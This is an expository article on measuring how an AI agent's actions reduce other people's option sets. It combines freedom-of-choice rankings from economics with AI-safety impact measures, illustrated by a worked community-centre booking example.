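# Measuring an AI agent's effect on other people's option sets

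## What it means for an AI agent to take away someone's options

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for someone by acting in the world, for example by booking a venue, buying goods or filing a form. *Choice via AI* (2026), a paper in the economics of choice, distinguishes agents from language models that only generate text, because an agent turns a person's intent into real procedures and makes choices along the way. Many of those choices affect people who didn't give the agent its task. If an agent buys the last seats on the morning train for its client, it hurts nobody and breaks no rule, but travellers who haven't yet booked can now take only the later trains.

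Two bodies of research are relevant to measuring such a loss. Economists and philosophers have spent decades on rules for ranking sets of alternatives by the freedom they give. Over the past ten years or so, AI safety researchers have built numerical penalties for agents that disturb their surroundings more than the task requires. They start from a situation and the goals that somebody could still reach from it, rather than from a list of alternatives as the economists do.

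### Option sets and freedom rankings

A person's *option set* is the set of all the alternatives they can actually choose from, of which they end up with exactly one. Economists also call it an opportunity set or a menu. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how people in ten countries compare such sets, illustrates the idea with two menus of fruit, one with an apple and an orange and the other with only an apple. A college course that is listed in the prospectus but has no places left isn't in anyone's option set, because nobody can actually choose it.

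A *preference* is an ordering of alternatives by how much a person wants them. *Utility* assigns numbers to the alternatives so that one has a higher utility than another exactly when the person prefers it. In the modern economic usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, theorists construct these numbers to fit the person's preferences, not to measure pleasure. When only the order matters, as it does for many purposes, utilities of 10, 9 and 2 carry the same information as 3, 2 and 1. Adding or averaging utilities makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful too.

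A *freedom ranking* is a rule for deciding when one option set offers at least as much freedom of choice as another. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist James Foster (2010) writes A R B for "set A offers at least as much freedom as set B". He normally requires that every set offer at least as much freedom as itself, and that if A R B and B R C, then A R C. He does not require R to rank every pair. The most cautious rule ranks A at least as high as B only if A contains everything in B. Under that rule, a menu of apple and orange ranks above a menu of apple alone, but a menu of apple alone and a menu of orange alone are unranked because neither contains the other.

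A person's preferences between options do not settle how to rank the sets she might choose from. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) consider someone who prefers x to y and compare the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}. If she makes the choice herself and cares only about what she ends up with, {x, y} is exactly as good as {x}, and both are better than {y}. If she also values having a choice, {x, y} is better than {x}. If the sets are ranked only by how much freedom they give her, {x} and {y} arguably tie, because neither gives her a choice. If a random device picks for her, {x, y} is worse than {x}, because she might get y. Ranking sets by freedom therefore requires first deciding who does the choosing and what the ranking is for.

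### Opportunity and process

Foster's main illustration is Jill, a new graduate who has just become a teacher. People would usually judge how well Jill has done by the job's salary, its benefits and the life that goes with it. Foster then describes three ways she might have come to have the job. In what he calls agenda manipulation, her society had already ruled out most other occupations as unsuitable for women, including civil engineering, the one she preferred. In preference manipulation, she lives in a small village whose people pressed her to follow the stated preferences of a local chieftain. In choice manipulation, a government official made the choice for her. Foster argues that learning about any of these may well change how we judge the result, even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway.

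All of this concerns the *process* aspect of freedom, which is how a choice comes about. Foster takes the term from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. The *opportunity* aspect is what a person can choose, given that she chooses freely. Suppose that nobody pressures Jill, but civil engineering is the only occupation open to her. Now suppose instead that she has many attractive occupations to choose from and picks civil engineering. She ends up in the same job, so judged only by outcomes, the two situations are equal. On the opportunity view, she has more freedom in the second.

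AI systems can interfere with how a person makes a choice without removing any options. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that such systems can preserve the appearance of a choice about, say, education or migration while weakening the person's ability to form, test, contest and revise it. In the formal model of *Choice via AI*, the agent picks the best option from the menu as it interprets it, so a distorted interpretation can change what the person gets even when the actual menu still contains every option.

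The measures that economists and AI researchers have built deal mostly with opportunity, but opportunity and process overlap. Striking civil engineering off Jill's list is a fault in the process on Foster's account, and it also makes her option set smaller. A measure of opportunity detects the smaller set, but not who shrank it or why. Some philosophers consider that a serious omission. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin holds that a person who cannot jump more than ten feet in the air lacks an ability and not a liberty, because only interference by other human beings takes away liberty. He thinks it wrongs a man "to block before him every door but one", however noble the prospect behind the last door.

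### States, rewards and what remains attainable

AI researchers often describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes its parts. At each step, the agent is in a *state*, which includes everything about the situation so far that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. The *reward function* determines the reward in each circumstance, and so defines the task.

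The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring it one, and, when the charge is low, to return to its base to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can, and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets how much less. At 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives at the next step, 9 if it arrives one step later, and 8.1 one step after that. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Discounting keeps endless sums finite. It also means a delay lowers the total even when the agent can still reach its goal.

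The reward an agent can expect from a given state depends on its *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) use *attainable utility* to mean the expected reward from a state under the best policy for a given reward function. Removing the can-collecting robot's charging base may lower its attainable utility even if nobody touches the cans.

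Each goal has its own attainable utility, and one event can change it for many goals at once. In an example from Turner and colleagues, paint spilt on a factory floor sets back every objective that involves a clean floor. Going hiking makes the airport take longer to reach. This approach closely resembles the economists' practice of valuing an option set by its best member, since both take the best result within reach for a fixed goal. The AI version also accounts for time and chance, so an option can become slower or less certain without disappearing.

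### Impact measures and baselines

AI researchers turned to these tools because they worried about side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. The designer can penalise knocking over the vase, but only if she thinks of it beforehand, and a real room contains many things she will not think of. The paper therefore suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general. It also concedes that side effects are a proxy for harm to other people, so there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

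An *impact measure* is a number for how much an agent's action changes the world, or changes what can be done in it. Designers usually subtract it from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the result as

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

where d is the measured deviation between two states and β sets how heavily it counts. They want a rule that stops an agent from breaking a vase on its shortest path but lets it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible acts would forbid both. The subtraction can separate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that walking round the vase costs the agent 1 unit of reward, that the omelette earns 20, and that breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 1. With β at 5, smashing the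 vase saves 1 and costs 5, so the agent walks round it; the omelette brings in 20 and costs 5, so the agent cooks. With β at 30 there would be no omelette. With β at 0.5 the vase would break.

The *baseline* is the situation with which one compares the results of the agent's action. It might be the state of the world when the agent started, or the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing. To allow the second comparison, researchers commonly give the agent a do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching it off for one step. The choice of baseline affects what is blamed for a loss of options. For example, an agent might buy the last seats on a morning train that a storm would have stopped anyway. The agent has taken no options from the other travellers compared with doing nothing, but they have lost the train compared with the world before the storm.

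In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this work, Naiff and Goel (2023) add a third element to the baseline and the measure, a model for predicting what an action will do. They explain why this model should cover only effects that someone could foresee. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can change when a child is conceived and so the whole later course of the world. Every action also rearranges an enormous number of atoms, so a measure of impact is useful only after someone has decided which changes matter to people.

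### Number, variety, value, and whose options

If the changes that matter are changes in what people can choose, one might track three quantities. *Number* is how many options a person has. *Variety* is how different those options are from one another. A shelf with ten brands of the same soap has many options but little variety. *Value* is how good the options are, as judged by the person choosing. Ferreira and colleagues give the usual objection to counting alone, which is that it treats a menu with one rotten apple as equal to a menu with one good apple.

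The three can diverge, and researchers disagree about which of them belong in a measure of freedom. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of the economic literature, places the number, range and diversity of options under the *extent* of freedom and treats freedom's value separately. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, likewise warns against confusing how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom contributes to her well-being. For Foster, what can be measured depends largely on what one knows about the person's preferences. Only the quantity of options can be measured if nothing is known about her preferences, but the measure can take quality into account once one preference is known. Measurement is harder when she may turn out to have any of several preferences and someone must assess her options before she finds out which.

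Unlike the economics, some of the AI work measures the agent's own options rather than other people's. Turner and colleagues compute their penalty from the agent's ability to reach various goals. Naiff and Goel call measures of this type indexical, meaning that they refer back to the agent itself. An agent's abilities and other people's often rise and fall together, as with the paint on the factory floor, but they don't have to. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it. The agent loses nothing, but others who need the tool must wait or go without.

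### A room in the community centre

A small example illustrates these differences. A booking agent needs a room in a community centre for its client. All the rooms are full, so the agent can get one only by having the centre cancel something. Ana, who lives nearby, can choose one of five activities there: Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, swimming or choir. She has not decided yet and may turn out to have any one of three preferences.

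| Ana's preference, if she turns out to be a | Spanish | Italian | Portuguese | Swimming | Choir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| language learner | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| swimmer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| singer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

A second resident, Ben, can reach only swimming and choir. The agent has three plans, and each would give its client an equally good room.

| Plan | Activities cancelled | What Ana can still choose | What Ben can still choose |
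|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian, Portuguese | Spanish, swimming, choir | swimming, choir |
| 2 | swimming | Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, choir | choir |
| 3 | choir | Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, swimming | swimming |

If the agent had booked nothing, all five activities would have gone ahead. The plans serve the client equally well and so earn the same task reward. Any difference between them must therefore come from their effects on Ana and Ben.

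Within a row, the utilities show what Ana would prefer and, if the size of the gaps is meaningful, by how much. Comparing rows also requires assuming that a 10 for Ana the singer is worth as much as a 10 for Ana the swimmer. The table gives no probabilities for the three preferences, so anyone whose measure relies on them must supply them. Ben has no row, and the booking agent knows only which two activities he can get to.

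## Counting options: the theorem of Pattanaik and Xu

The easiest way to compare the booking agent's three plans is to count the activities that each leaves Ana. This applies the counting rule, under which option set A offers at least as much freedom as option set B exactly when A contains at least as many options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three plausible conditions on a freedom ranking and proved that only the counting rule meets all of them, though many economists find the rule naive. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, traces a literature on measuring a person's freedom back to their paper.

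### The three axioms

An axiom here is a condition that a ranking must satisfy. As before, A R B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B. In addition, A P B means that A offers strictly more freedom, and A I B means that the two offer the same amount.

The *no-choice axiom* makes all sets with a single option equal:

{x} I {y}, for any options x and y.

Under this axiom, someone who can only take Spanish is exactly as free as someone who can only swim. Jones and Sugden had proposed it earlier, as Barberà and colleagues point out, but Pattanaik and Xu did not know of their work.

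According to the *expansion axiom*, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone:

{x, y} P {x}, for any two different options x and y.

This holds no matter how bad y is. Foster mentions the economist Walter Bossert's objection that the approach assumes people control their choices completely and never end up with a bad option by accident.

Under the *independence axiom*, adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, leaves their ranking as it was. With ∪ for joining two sets together,

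A R B if and only if A ∪ {x} R B ∪ {x}, for any x that is in neither A nor B.

None of the three axioms requires the ranking to compare every pair of sets. That turns out to be a consequence of combining them.

### Why only counting satisfies them

Counting satisfies all three axioms, because every single option counts as one, two is more than one, and adding one to both counts doesn't change which is larger. Foster proves the harder claim, that no other ranking satisfies them, by extending the axioms from very small sets to sets of any size.

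Any ranking that satisfies the axioms must rank sets of equal size as equal. By the no-choice axiom, {Spanish} ties with {swimming}. Adding Italian to both preserves the tie by independence, so {Spanish, Italian} I {swimming, Italian}. Likewise, {Italian} ties with {choir}, and adding swimming to both gives {swimming, Italian} I {swimming, choir}. Two language courses therefore offer as much freedom as swimming and choir. The same argument works for any two sets of equal size, because one can turn either set into the other by swapping options one at a time, and no swap changes the amount of freedom.

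Next, let B be any set, x an option outside B, and y an option in B. The expansion axiom gives {x, y} P {y}. Adding the remaining members of B to both sides, one by one, turns the left side into B ∪ {x} and the right side into B. Independence preserves the ranking at each step, so B ∪ {x} P B, which means that adding an option always makes a set strictly freer.

The comparison of any two sets A and B now follows, where |A| is the number of options in A. If |A| ≥ |B|, then A has a subset C with the same number of options as B. A offers at least as much freedom as C, and C ties with B, so A R B. If |A| < |B|, then B has a subset C with the same number of options as A. B offers strictly more freedom than C, and C ties with A, so A R B is false. Therefore A R B holds exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, which is the counting rule.

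### Which axiom does the work

Foster then loosens the axioms to find out which of them produces this result. He replaces the expansion axiom, under which even a worthless second option adds freedom, with the milder condition that a second option never reduces freedom, or {x, y} R {x}. Only one further ranking becomes possible, so the strict form of the axiom serves only to exclude that ranking. If {x, y} P {x} for some pair, then every two-option set must beat every one-option set, because all two-option sets tie with one another and so do all one-option sets. The ranking is then counting again. If instead {x, y} I {x} for every pair, a second option never adds anything, and by independence neither does a third or a fourth, so all option sets are equally free. Foster calls this the trivial ranking. Under it, the booking agent could cancel every activity but one without reducing Ana's freedom.

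Independence is more open to criticism. Foster accepts that adding an option to two sets shouldn't upset their ranking, but he finds it restrictive to require the same when an option is removed. Suppose a job as a clerk offers someone more than a job as a dishwasher, and she would take a job as a pilot over either. One might well say that {clerk, pilot} and {dishwasher, pilot} offer her the same freedom. Full independence forbids this, because if these two sets tie, {clerk} and {dishwasher} must tie as well.

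If the axiom covers only adding, and the milder expansion condition stays in place, Foster shows that the possible rankings are those that count up to a ceiling k:

A R B if and only if min(|A|, k) ≥ min(|B|, k).

Each extra option adds freedom up to a ceiling of k options, and further options add none. A ceiling of one gives the trivial ranking, and a ceiling equal to the number of all conceivable options gives ordinary counting. With a ceiling of four, cancelling only swimming or only choir doesn't reduce Ana's measured freedom, because four activities remain, but plan 1 lowers it by one. With a ceiling of three, none of the plans reduces it.

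All these rankings treat options as interchangeable, and Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom matters most. This axiom applies only to sets with a single option, and it ranks them all equally. But if adding the same options to both sets in a comparison doesn't change their ranking, any two sets of the same size must also rank equally.

### Counting Ana's options

Ana starts with five options. Plan 1 leaves her three, and plans 2 and 3 leave her four each, so plan 1 ranks last by count and the other two tie. A designer who subtracted one unit of reward for every option Ana loses would steer the agent away from plan 1. For Ben, plan 1 ranks first, because he keeps both of his activities under it and only one under plan 2 or plan 3.

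Steiner's index of freedom, which Barberà and colleagues describe, is the fraction of actions on a given list that a person is free to take. Ana scores 3/5 under plan 1 and 4/5 under plans 2 and 3. The index gives the same order as the count as long as the list stays fixed, but it makes clear that somebody has to draw up the list.

Ana's utilities count against this ranking, because the plan it ranks last is the only one sure to leave her favourite activity available. Under plan 1 she can reach a utility of 10 whether she turns out to be a language learner, a swimmer or a singer. Under plan 2 the best she can do as a swimmer is choir, at 5, and under plan 3 the best she can do as a singer is swimming, at 6.

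### Dreadful and excellent options

Sen attacked the no-choice axiom for this reason. In an example that Barberà and colleagues quote, he wants to walk home from the office. In one situation he may only hop home on one leg, and in another he may only walk normally. Under the axiom, he is equally free in both because each contains a single option, but Sen finds it absurd to call him effectively as free when he can only hop. A similar argument counts against the expansion axiom, since permission to hop doesn't really add to the freedom of someone who can already walk. The problem is worse for larger sets, because counting ranks three dreadful options equal to three excellent ones and ranks four dreadful options above those three excellent ones.

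Some philosophers don't accept that a measure of freedom must therefore include preferences. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) holds that preferences affect how valuable someone's freedom is, but not what freedom consists in. On that view, Sen's example shows that walking is worth more than hopping, but the amount of freedom may be equal in both cases.

Counting also avoids a difficulty that Costella describes for rankings based on preferences. Suppose a man would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but a new government bans medical education and he comes to prefer farming. Judged by his new preferences, he has lost nothing, because he can still farm. Counting still registers the loss of one option, whatever he now prefers. Costella does not see this as a reason to return to counting, because she thinks preference-based rankings can handle such cases if they take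 account of what a choice lets a person express about herself.

Foster gives a more limited defence, reading the theorem as an account of what one can say about freedom with unrealistically little information. If the measurer cannot tell one option from another, they can do little except count the options, with or without a ceiling, and there is no point objecting that the rule ignores quality. The booking agent is roughly in this position with Ben, but not with Ana. Where preferences are known, Foster thinks supporters of the no-choice axiom need to explain why a measure should ignore those preferences.

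### Weighted counting

One repair is to give each option x a positive weight w(x), according to its importance, and to compare totals:

A R B if and only if the sum of w(x) over the options in A is at least the sum over the options in B.

Ordinary counting is the special case where all weights are equal. Unequal weights violate the no-choice axiom, because {x} ranks above {y} whenever x has the larger weight, but the rule still satisfies expansion and independence. Foster only asks whether axioms of those two types might be enough to guarantee that suitable weights exist.

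Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy for a setting where several people share a limited supply of options. A single ranking compares every pair of option sets, whoever holds them. The theorem assumes that a set always offers more freedom than any smaller set inside it, and that redistributing options among people cannot make everyone freer. Any ranking that meets these conditions is a weighted count. A weighted count meets the second condition because redistribution leaves the total weight across people unchanged, so it cannot raise everyone's count.

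Suppose, with invented weights, that each language course weighs 1 and that swimming and choir weigh 3 each. Plan 1 then lowers Ana's total by 2, while plans 2 and 3 lower it by 3 each, so plan 1 goes from worst to best. If swimming and choir weigh 2 each, all three plans lower her total by 2 and the measure ranks them equally. The ranking depends on the weights, and the theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't give their values for any real case. Sen says that weighting capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be, against one another is "inescapably evaluational". The same applies to Ana's activities, so an AI agent that uses a weighted count relies on somebody's judgement of what matters to her.

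A fixed weight also cannot depend on what else is in the set. Losing Italian lowers Ana's total by 1 whether she still has Spanish and Portuguese or has no language courses left.

### Near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu saw this weakness in their rule. In their example, which van Hees recounts, the options are ways to travel. The no-choice axiom implies that {train} offers as much freedom as {blue car}. If we add a red car to both sets, the independence axiom implies that {train, red car} offers as much freedom as {blue car, red car}. Yet a choice between a train and a car seems to offer more freedom than a choice between two cars of different colours.

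The same result can occur with Ana's activities. A fourth plan that cancels swimming and choir but leaves her the three language courses would rank equal by counting to plan 1, which leaves her Spanish, swimming and choir.

Van Hees reports that Pattanaik and Xu regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. They thought the rule that follows from the axioms was so naive that at least one axiom had to be weakened or dropped, and they suggested giving up independence. Pattanaik and Xu also call counting a "naive principle" in their own summary of the paper, and Barberà and colleagues, one of whom is Pattanaik, list the two among those who find it too naive. The 1990 paper is therefore poor support for building counting into an AI system.

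Van Hees also identifies the assumption about similarity that counting requires. He supposes that a number measures how different any two options are, and he considers replacements for independence that use it. Under one replacement, if A and B are equally free, then adding x to both makes A at least as free as B exactly when x differs from A by at least as much as it differs from B. He proves that counting can satisfy this condition only if every option is equally different from every other, so Spanish would have to be as different from Portuguese as it is from swimming. Rules that drop this assumption need a measure of similarity, which brings its own difficulties.

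### How finely to divide the options

Even if we accept counting as the measure, we have to decide what counts as one option. The community centre could describe the same programme in several ways, and the description affects the count.

| How the centre describes its programme | Options Ana loses under plan 1 | Under plan 2 | Under plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five activities | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Swimming divided into three weekly sessions | 2 | 3 | 1 |
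| Spanish, Italian and Portuguese merged into "a language course" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Plan 1 is the worst for Ana in the first row and the best in the last, although the same people teach in the same rooms. If a booking agent counted the entries in the centre's database, its count would depend on how the person who set up the database had divided them. AI researchers who reward an agent for the number of states that somebody else can reach face a similar problem, because the designer decides what counts as a separate state.

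Philosophers who study decisions also face this problem. In *Newly published*, a post about his paper on the objects of choice, Schwarz says that working out what an agent's options are is a lot harder than people often assume. Elsewhere he discusses Bob, who can press a button and can also turn on a light by pressing it. There are several rival ways to divide what Bob can bring about into options, and it takes some argument to show that one is right. Schwarz has suggested limiting how detailed options may be, perhaps by excluding details that are not fully under the person's control. This would prevent someone from inflating a count by listing every exact way Ana's arm might enter the water, but it wouldn't settle whether three weekly swimming sessions are one option or three, since she can choose freely among them.

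Some choices have no natural units to count. If Ana can hire a pool lane for any length of time between ten minutes and an hour, she has infinitely many options, and she still has infinitely many after the agent's booking cuts the maximum to half an hour. Barberà and colleagues point out that the option sets in ordinary economic theory, such as everything a consumer can afford, are usually infinite in this way. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed conditions for ranking such sets, and ranking them by volume is one way to meet those conditions. For a single quantity like time, volume is the length of the range, so Ana's range falls from fifty minutes to twenty. The drop is the same whether or not she ever wanted to swim for more than half an hour.

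## Variety: when a lost option has close substitutes

If the booking agent cancels Italian, Ana can still take Spanish or Portuguese, but if it cancels choir, she has no other music option. Under the counting rule, each cancellation is one lost option. Economists have tried to capture the difference by measuring the range a set of options spans, the number of groups of similar options in it, or the combined attributes of its options.

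### The range of a set

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of Choice*, proposed comparing sets by their range. Each option becomes a point in a space that has one axis for every measurable characteristic. The *convex hull* of a set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. On a flat map, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Ryan (2016), in *Essentiality and Convexity in the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, states the condition at the centre of her approach:

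Adding an option x to a set A produces a set that ranks strictly above A if x lies outside the convex hull of A, and equal to A if x lies inside it.

An option that falls between existing ones therefore adds nothing.

Suppose we score Ana's activities for physical effort, using invented numbers: 1 for each language course, 3 for choir and 9 for swimming. Her range runs from 1 to 9. Plan 1 preserves this range because it keeps one language and swimming. Plan 3 also preserves it, because choir lies between the other two. Only plan 2 narrows the range, to between 1 and 3. Now suppose we add a second axis for music, on which choir scores 10 and everything else scores 0. The activities form a triangle with choir at one corner, and cancelling choir reduces it to a line. Plan 3 now counts as harmful only because we added a characteristic.

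Ryan objects that these axes usually differ between people and that an outside observer cannot see them. He instead starts from how a person ranks option sets and infers which options lie between others for that person.

Van Hees raises a different objection, which supposes that political opinions lie on a scale from left to right. By Klemisch-Ahlert's ranking, a country that permits only the two extreme opinions offers as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything between them, which seems odd. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this result. She thinks freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions people may express, and that also letting them voice ordinary ones does not increase it. Van Hees answers that many Western countries allow every position except those on the extreme right, and by her ranking they would have less freedom of speech than a country that allows only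 the extremes. For options that differ in a single aspect, such as duration, *Measuring one-dimensional diversity* (2022) proposes a measure in which the greatest dissimilarity is only one of several factors.

### Groups of similar options

In 2000, ten years after their counting theorem, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule that needs no axes. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) describes it. Someone first decides, for every pair of options, whether the two are similar, then sorts the set into as few groups as possible so that all the options within a group are similar to one another. A set that needs more groups is more diverse.

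If the three languages are similar to one another and no other activities are, Ana starts with three groups. Plan 1 leaves all three, while plans 2 and 3 leave two each. The fourth plan from the last section, which cancels both swimming and choir, leaves one. The rule ranks plan 1 first, whereas counting ranked it last.

Pattanaik and Xu derive the rule from three axioms:

- All sets with a single option are equally diverse.
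- Take a set whose options are all similar to one another. Adding an option similar to all of them changes nothing, and adding one that is dissimilar to at least one of them makes the set more diverse.
- Suppose A is at least as diverse as B, and one adds to each a further group of mutually similar options, the group added to A being at least as diverse as the group added to B. A must then stay at least as diverse as B, and strictly more diverse if it was so before. This applies only when the addition raises the smallest number of groups into which one can sort A.

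The similarity rule is the only reflexive and transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms. The first two are easy to accept. The third gives the rule less independent support than it appears to, because it already refers to the smallest number of groups, which is the quantity the rule uses as its measure. *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (Lahiri, 2001) derives the same rule from different axioms, which also take the similarity relation as given.

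The result can depend on a single judgement of similarity. Suppose someone decides that Portuguese is similar to both Spanish and Italian, but that Spanish and Italian are not similar to each other. The languages now need two groups, so Ana starts with four groups in total. Plans 1, 2 and 3 each leave three groups, so they tie, whereas before there was a clear winner.

The rule also doesn't allow for degrees of similarity. Van Hees points out that if a train is dissimilar to a bus and also to a glass of red wine, then under the rule a choice between train and bus is exactly as diverse as a choice between train and wine. If no two options are similar, the rule just counts them.

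Close substitutes create another problem when someone assesses several actions. Ryan calls an option *essential* to a set if removing it reduces the freedom that the set offers. He shows that the essential options alone offer as much freedom as the whole set only if any two options that can each be removed without loss can also be removed together without loss. Substitutes break this condition. When Spanish and Italian are the only languages left, Ana can lose either without losing a group, but she can't lose both. Three booking agents might each cancel a different language course, compare the result with the full programme, and correctly report no loss of variety, even though together they had removed every language.

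### Attributes and their weights

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, developed a measure that can give credit for both number and variety. Each option has certain attributes, and each attribute f has a weight λ(f) that is zero or more. The diversity of a set S is

v(S) = the sum of λ(f) over every attribute f that at least one option in S has.

Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. Nehring and Puppe apply this mainly to biology. Their handbook chapter *Diversity* uses the example of a world of whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so the value of the pair is the value of whales plus the value of rhinoceroses, minus the weight of "mammal", which would otherwise count twice. If "mammal" is the only shared attribute that matters, whales and sharks have no attribute in common, so the value of that pair is the sum of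 their separate values.

A new option adds the weight of whatever attributes the set did not yet have. An option therefore never reduces diversity, and it never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Measures based on *entropy*, however, reflect how evenly a population is spread over types, so adding more copies of a common type can lower them. They would be strange as measures of freedom, because a fourth language course could then lower Ana's measured freedom.

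Nehring and Puppe derive the formula from how someone would rank lotteries over sets, for example conservation policies that might save one group of species or another. Suppose she ranks them by expected utility. The key axiom is that if one lottery gives every attribute at least as high a chance of surviving as another does, she must rank the first at least as high as the second. Her utility for sets then has to take the form above, with no negative weights. The axiom doesn't determine the weights, but a complete set of values v determines them uniquely.

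Now give each of Ana's activities an attribute of its own, with weight 1, and give each of the three kinds (language, exercise and music) weight w. The full programme scores 5 + 3w. Plan 1 leaves three activities and all three kinds, or 3 + 3w. Plans 2 and 3 each leave four activities and two kinds, or 4 + 2w. Plan 1 is therefore the least harmful exactly when

3 + 3w > 4 + 2w, that is, when w > 1.

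| Weight of each kind | Ana's loss under plan 1 | Under plan 2 or 3 | Under the fourth plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

At w = 0 the measure is the counting rule. If only the kinds have weight, the measure ranks Ana's sets by number of groups, as the similarity rule does. Weights between these extremes trade number against variety continuously. If each activity's own attribute weighs u instead of 1, plan 1 lowers the measure for Ana by 2u and plans 2 and 3 lower it by u + w, so the threshold is w = u. The designer has to decide whether it matters more that an activity is the only one of its kind left or that it is a separate activity, because the formula doesn't determine this.

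The measure does solve one problem with weighted counting, under which losing Italian lowered Ana's score by the same amount whether or not she still had other language courses. Under this measure, losing Italian lowers her score by 1 if Spanish or Portuguese remains, and by 1 + w if Italian was the last language course.

Measuring variety this way can require a long list of weights, one for each attribute. Any non-empty group of options might share an attribute, so n options have up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes. That is 31 for Ana's five activities and more than a million for twenty. When the attributes form a hierarchy, as Ana's do, it is enough to judge how much each option differs from each of the others, which takes at most n(n − 1) numbers, or 380 for twenty options. One can then add the options one at a time, and each contributes its difference from the nearest option already included.

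Outside such cases, pairwise differences can mislead. Nehring and Puppe show this with points on a four-dimensional cube, which can stand for courses with four yes-or-no features: at the weekend, outdoors, in a group, and for beginners. The first course has none of these features, the second is a group course for beginners, and the third is a group course at the weekend. The centre can add either an outdoor group course or a weekend course for beginners. Whichever it adds, any two of the four courses differ in exactly two features. Yet only the outdoor course gives people a choice between indoors and outdoors, so the set that includes it is more diverse if attributes of the same generality have equal weight. Nehring and Puppe also note that hierarchies are a less natural model for opportunity than for some other applications. For example, a choir that sings in Italian would share an attribute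 with the Italian course but not with the Spanish one.

### Van Hees's difficulties

Van Hees replaces the independence axiom with one that considers how much an added option x differs from each set. If sets A and B are tied, adding x to both puts the set from which x differs more ahead. If A is already ahead, and x differs from A at least as much as from B, then A stays ahead. Applying this axiom requires a measure of distance between an option and a set, and the most familiar is the distance to the set's nearest member.

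That choice leads to a contradiction. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece of one, two, three and four weeks. By the no-choice axiom, {1} ties with {4}. Adding the three-week holiday to both gives {1, 3} P {3, 4}, because it differs by two weeks from the one-week holiday but by only one week from the four-week holiday. Adding the two-week holiday then gives {1, 2, 3} P {2, 3, 4}, because it differs by one week from the nearest member of either set. If the two-week holiday is added first, the same reasoning gives {2, 4} P {1, 2} and then {2, 3, 4} P {1, 2, 3}. The two orders of adding the holidays therefore rank the same pair of sets in opposite ways.

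Using the farthest member fails in the same way, and a mixture of nearest and farthest fails under a somewhat stronger axiom. Van Hees attributes these failures to lost information, since these distances ignore most of the set. He therefore tries distances that use every member, such as the sum. Ranking sets by the sum of all the distances within them is consistent, but it overrates near-copies. If two options lie at 0 and 10 on a scale, a third at 5 adds 5 + 5 = 10 to the total, but a near-copy of the first option, at −0.1, adds 0.1 + 10.1 = 10.2. When van Hees adds the modest requirement that a near-copy never contribute more than a clearly distinct option, the sum and the average also lead to contradictions.

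Bossert and colleagues avoid the result above by weakening independence further. Their measure takes the option closest to the rest of the set, records its distance from its nearest neighbour, removes it, and repeats until the set is empty. The set's diversity is the sum of these distances. If several options are equally close to a neighbour, the one whose next-nearest neighbour is closest goes first. In both {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, the middle holiday goes first and adds 1. The remaining two are two weeks apart and add 2, so both sets score 3 and tie, as they should. Their independence axiom applies only when the procedure would remove the added option first from each enlarged set. The proof above therefore fails, because in {2, 3, 4} the procedure removes the three-week holiday first, not the two-week one. The ranking coincides with an earlier measure by the economist Martin Weitzman. According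 to Nehring and Puppe, Weitzman's general formula is flawed because an option can add more to a set when the set already contains more.

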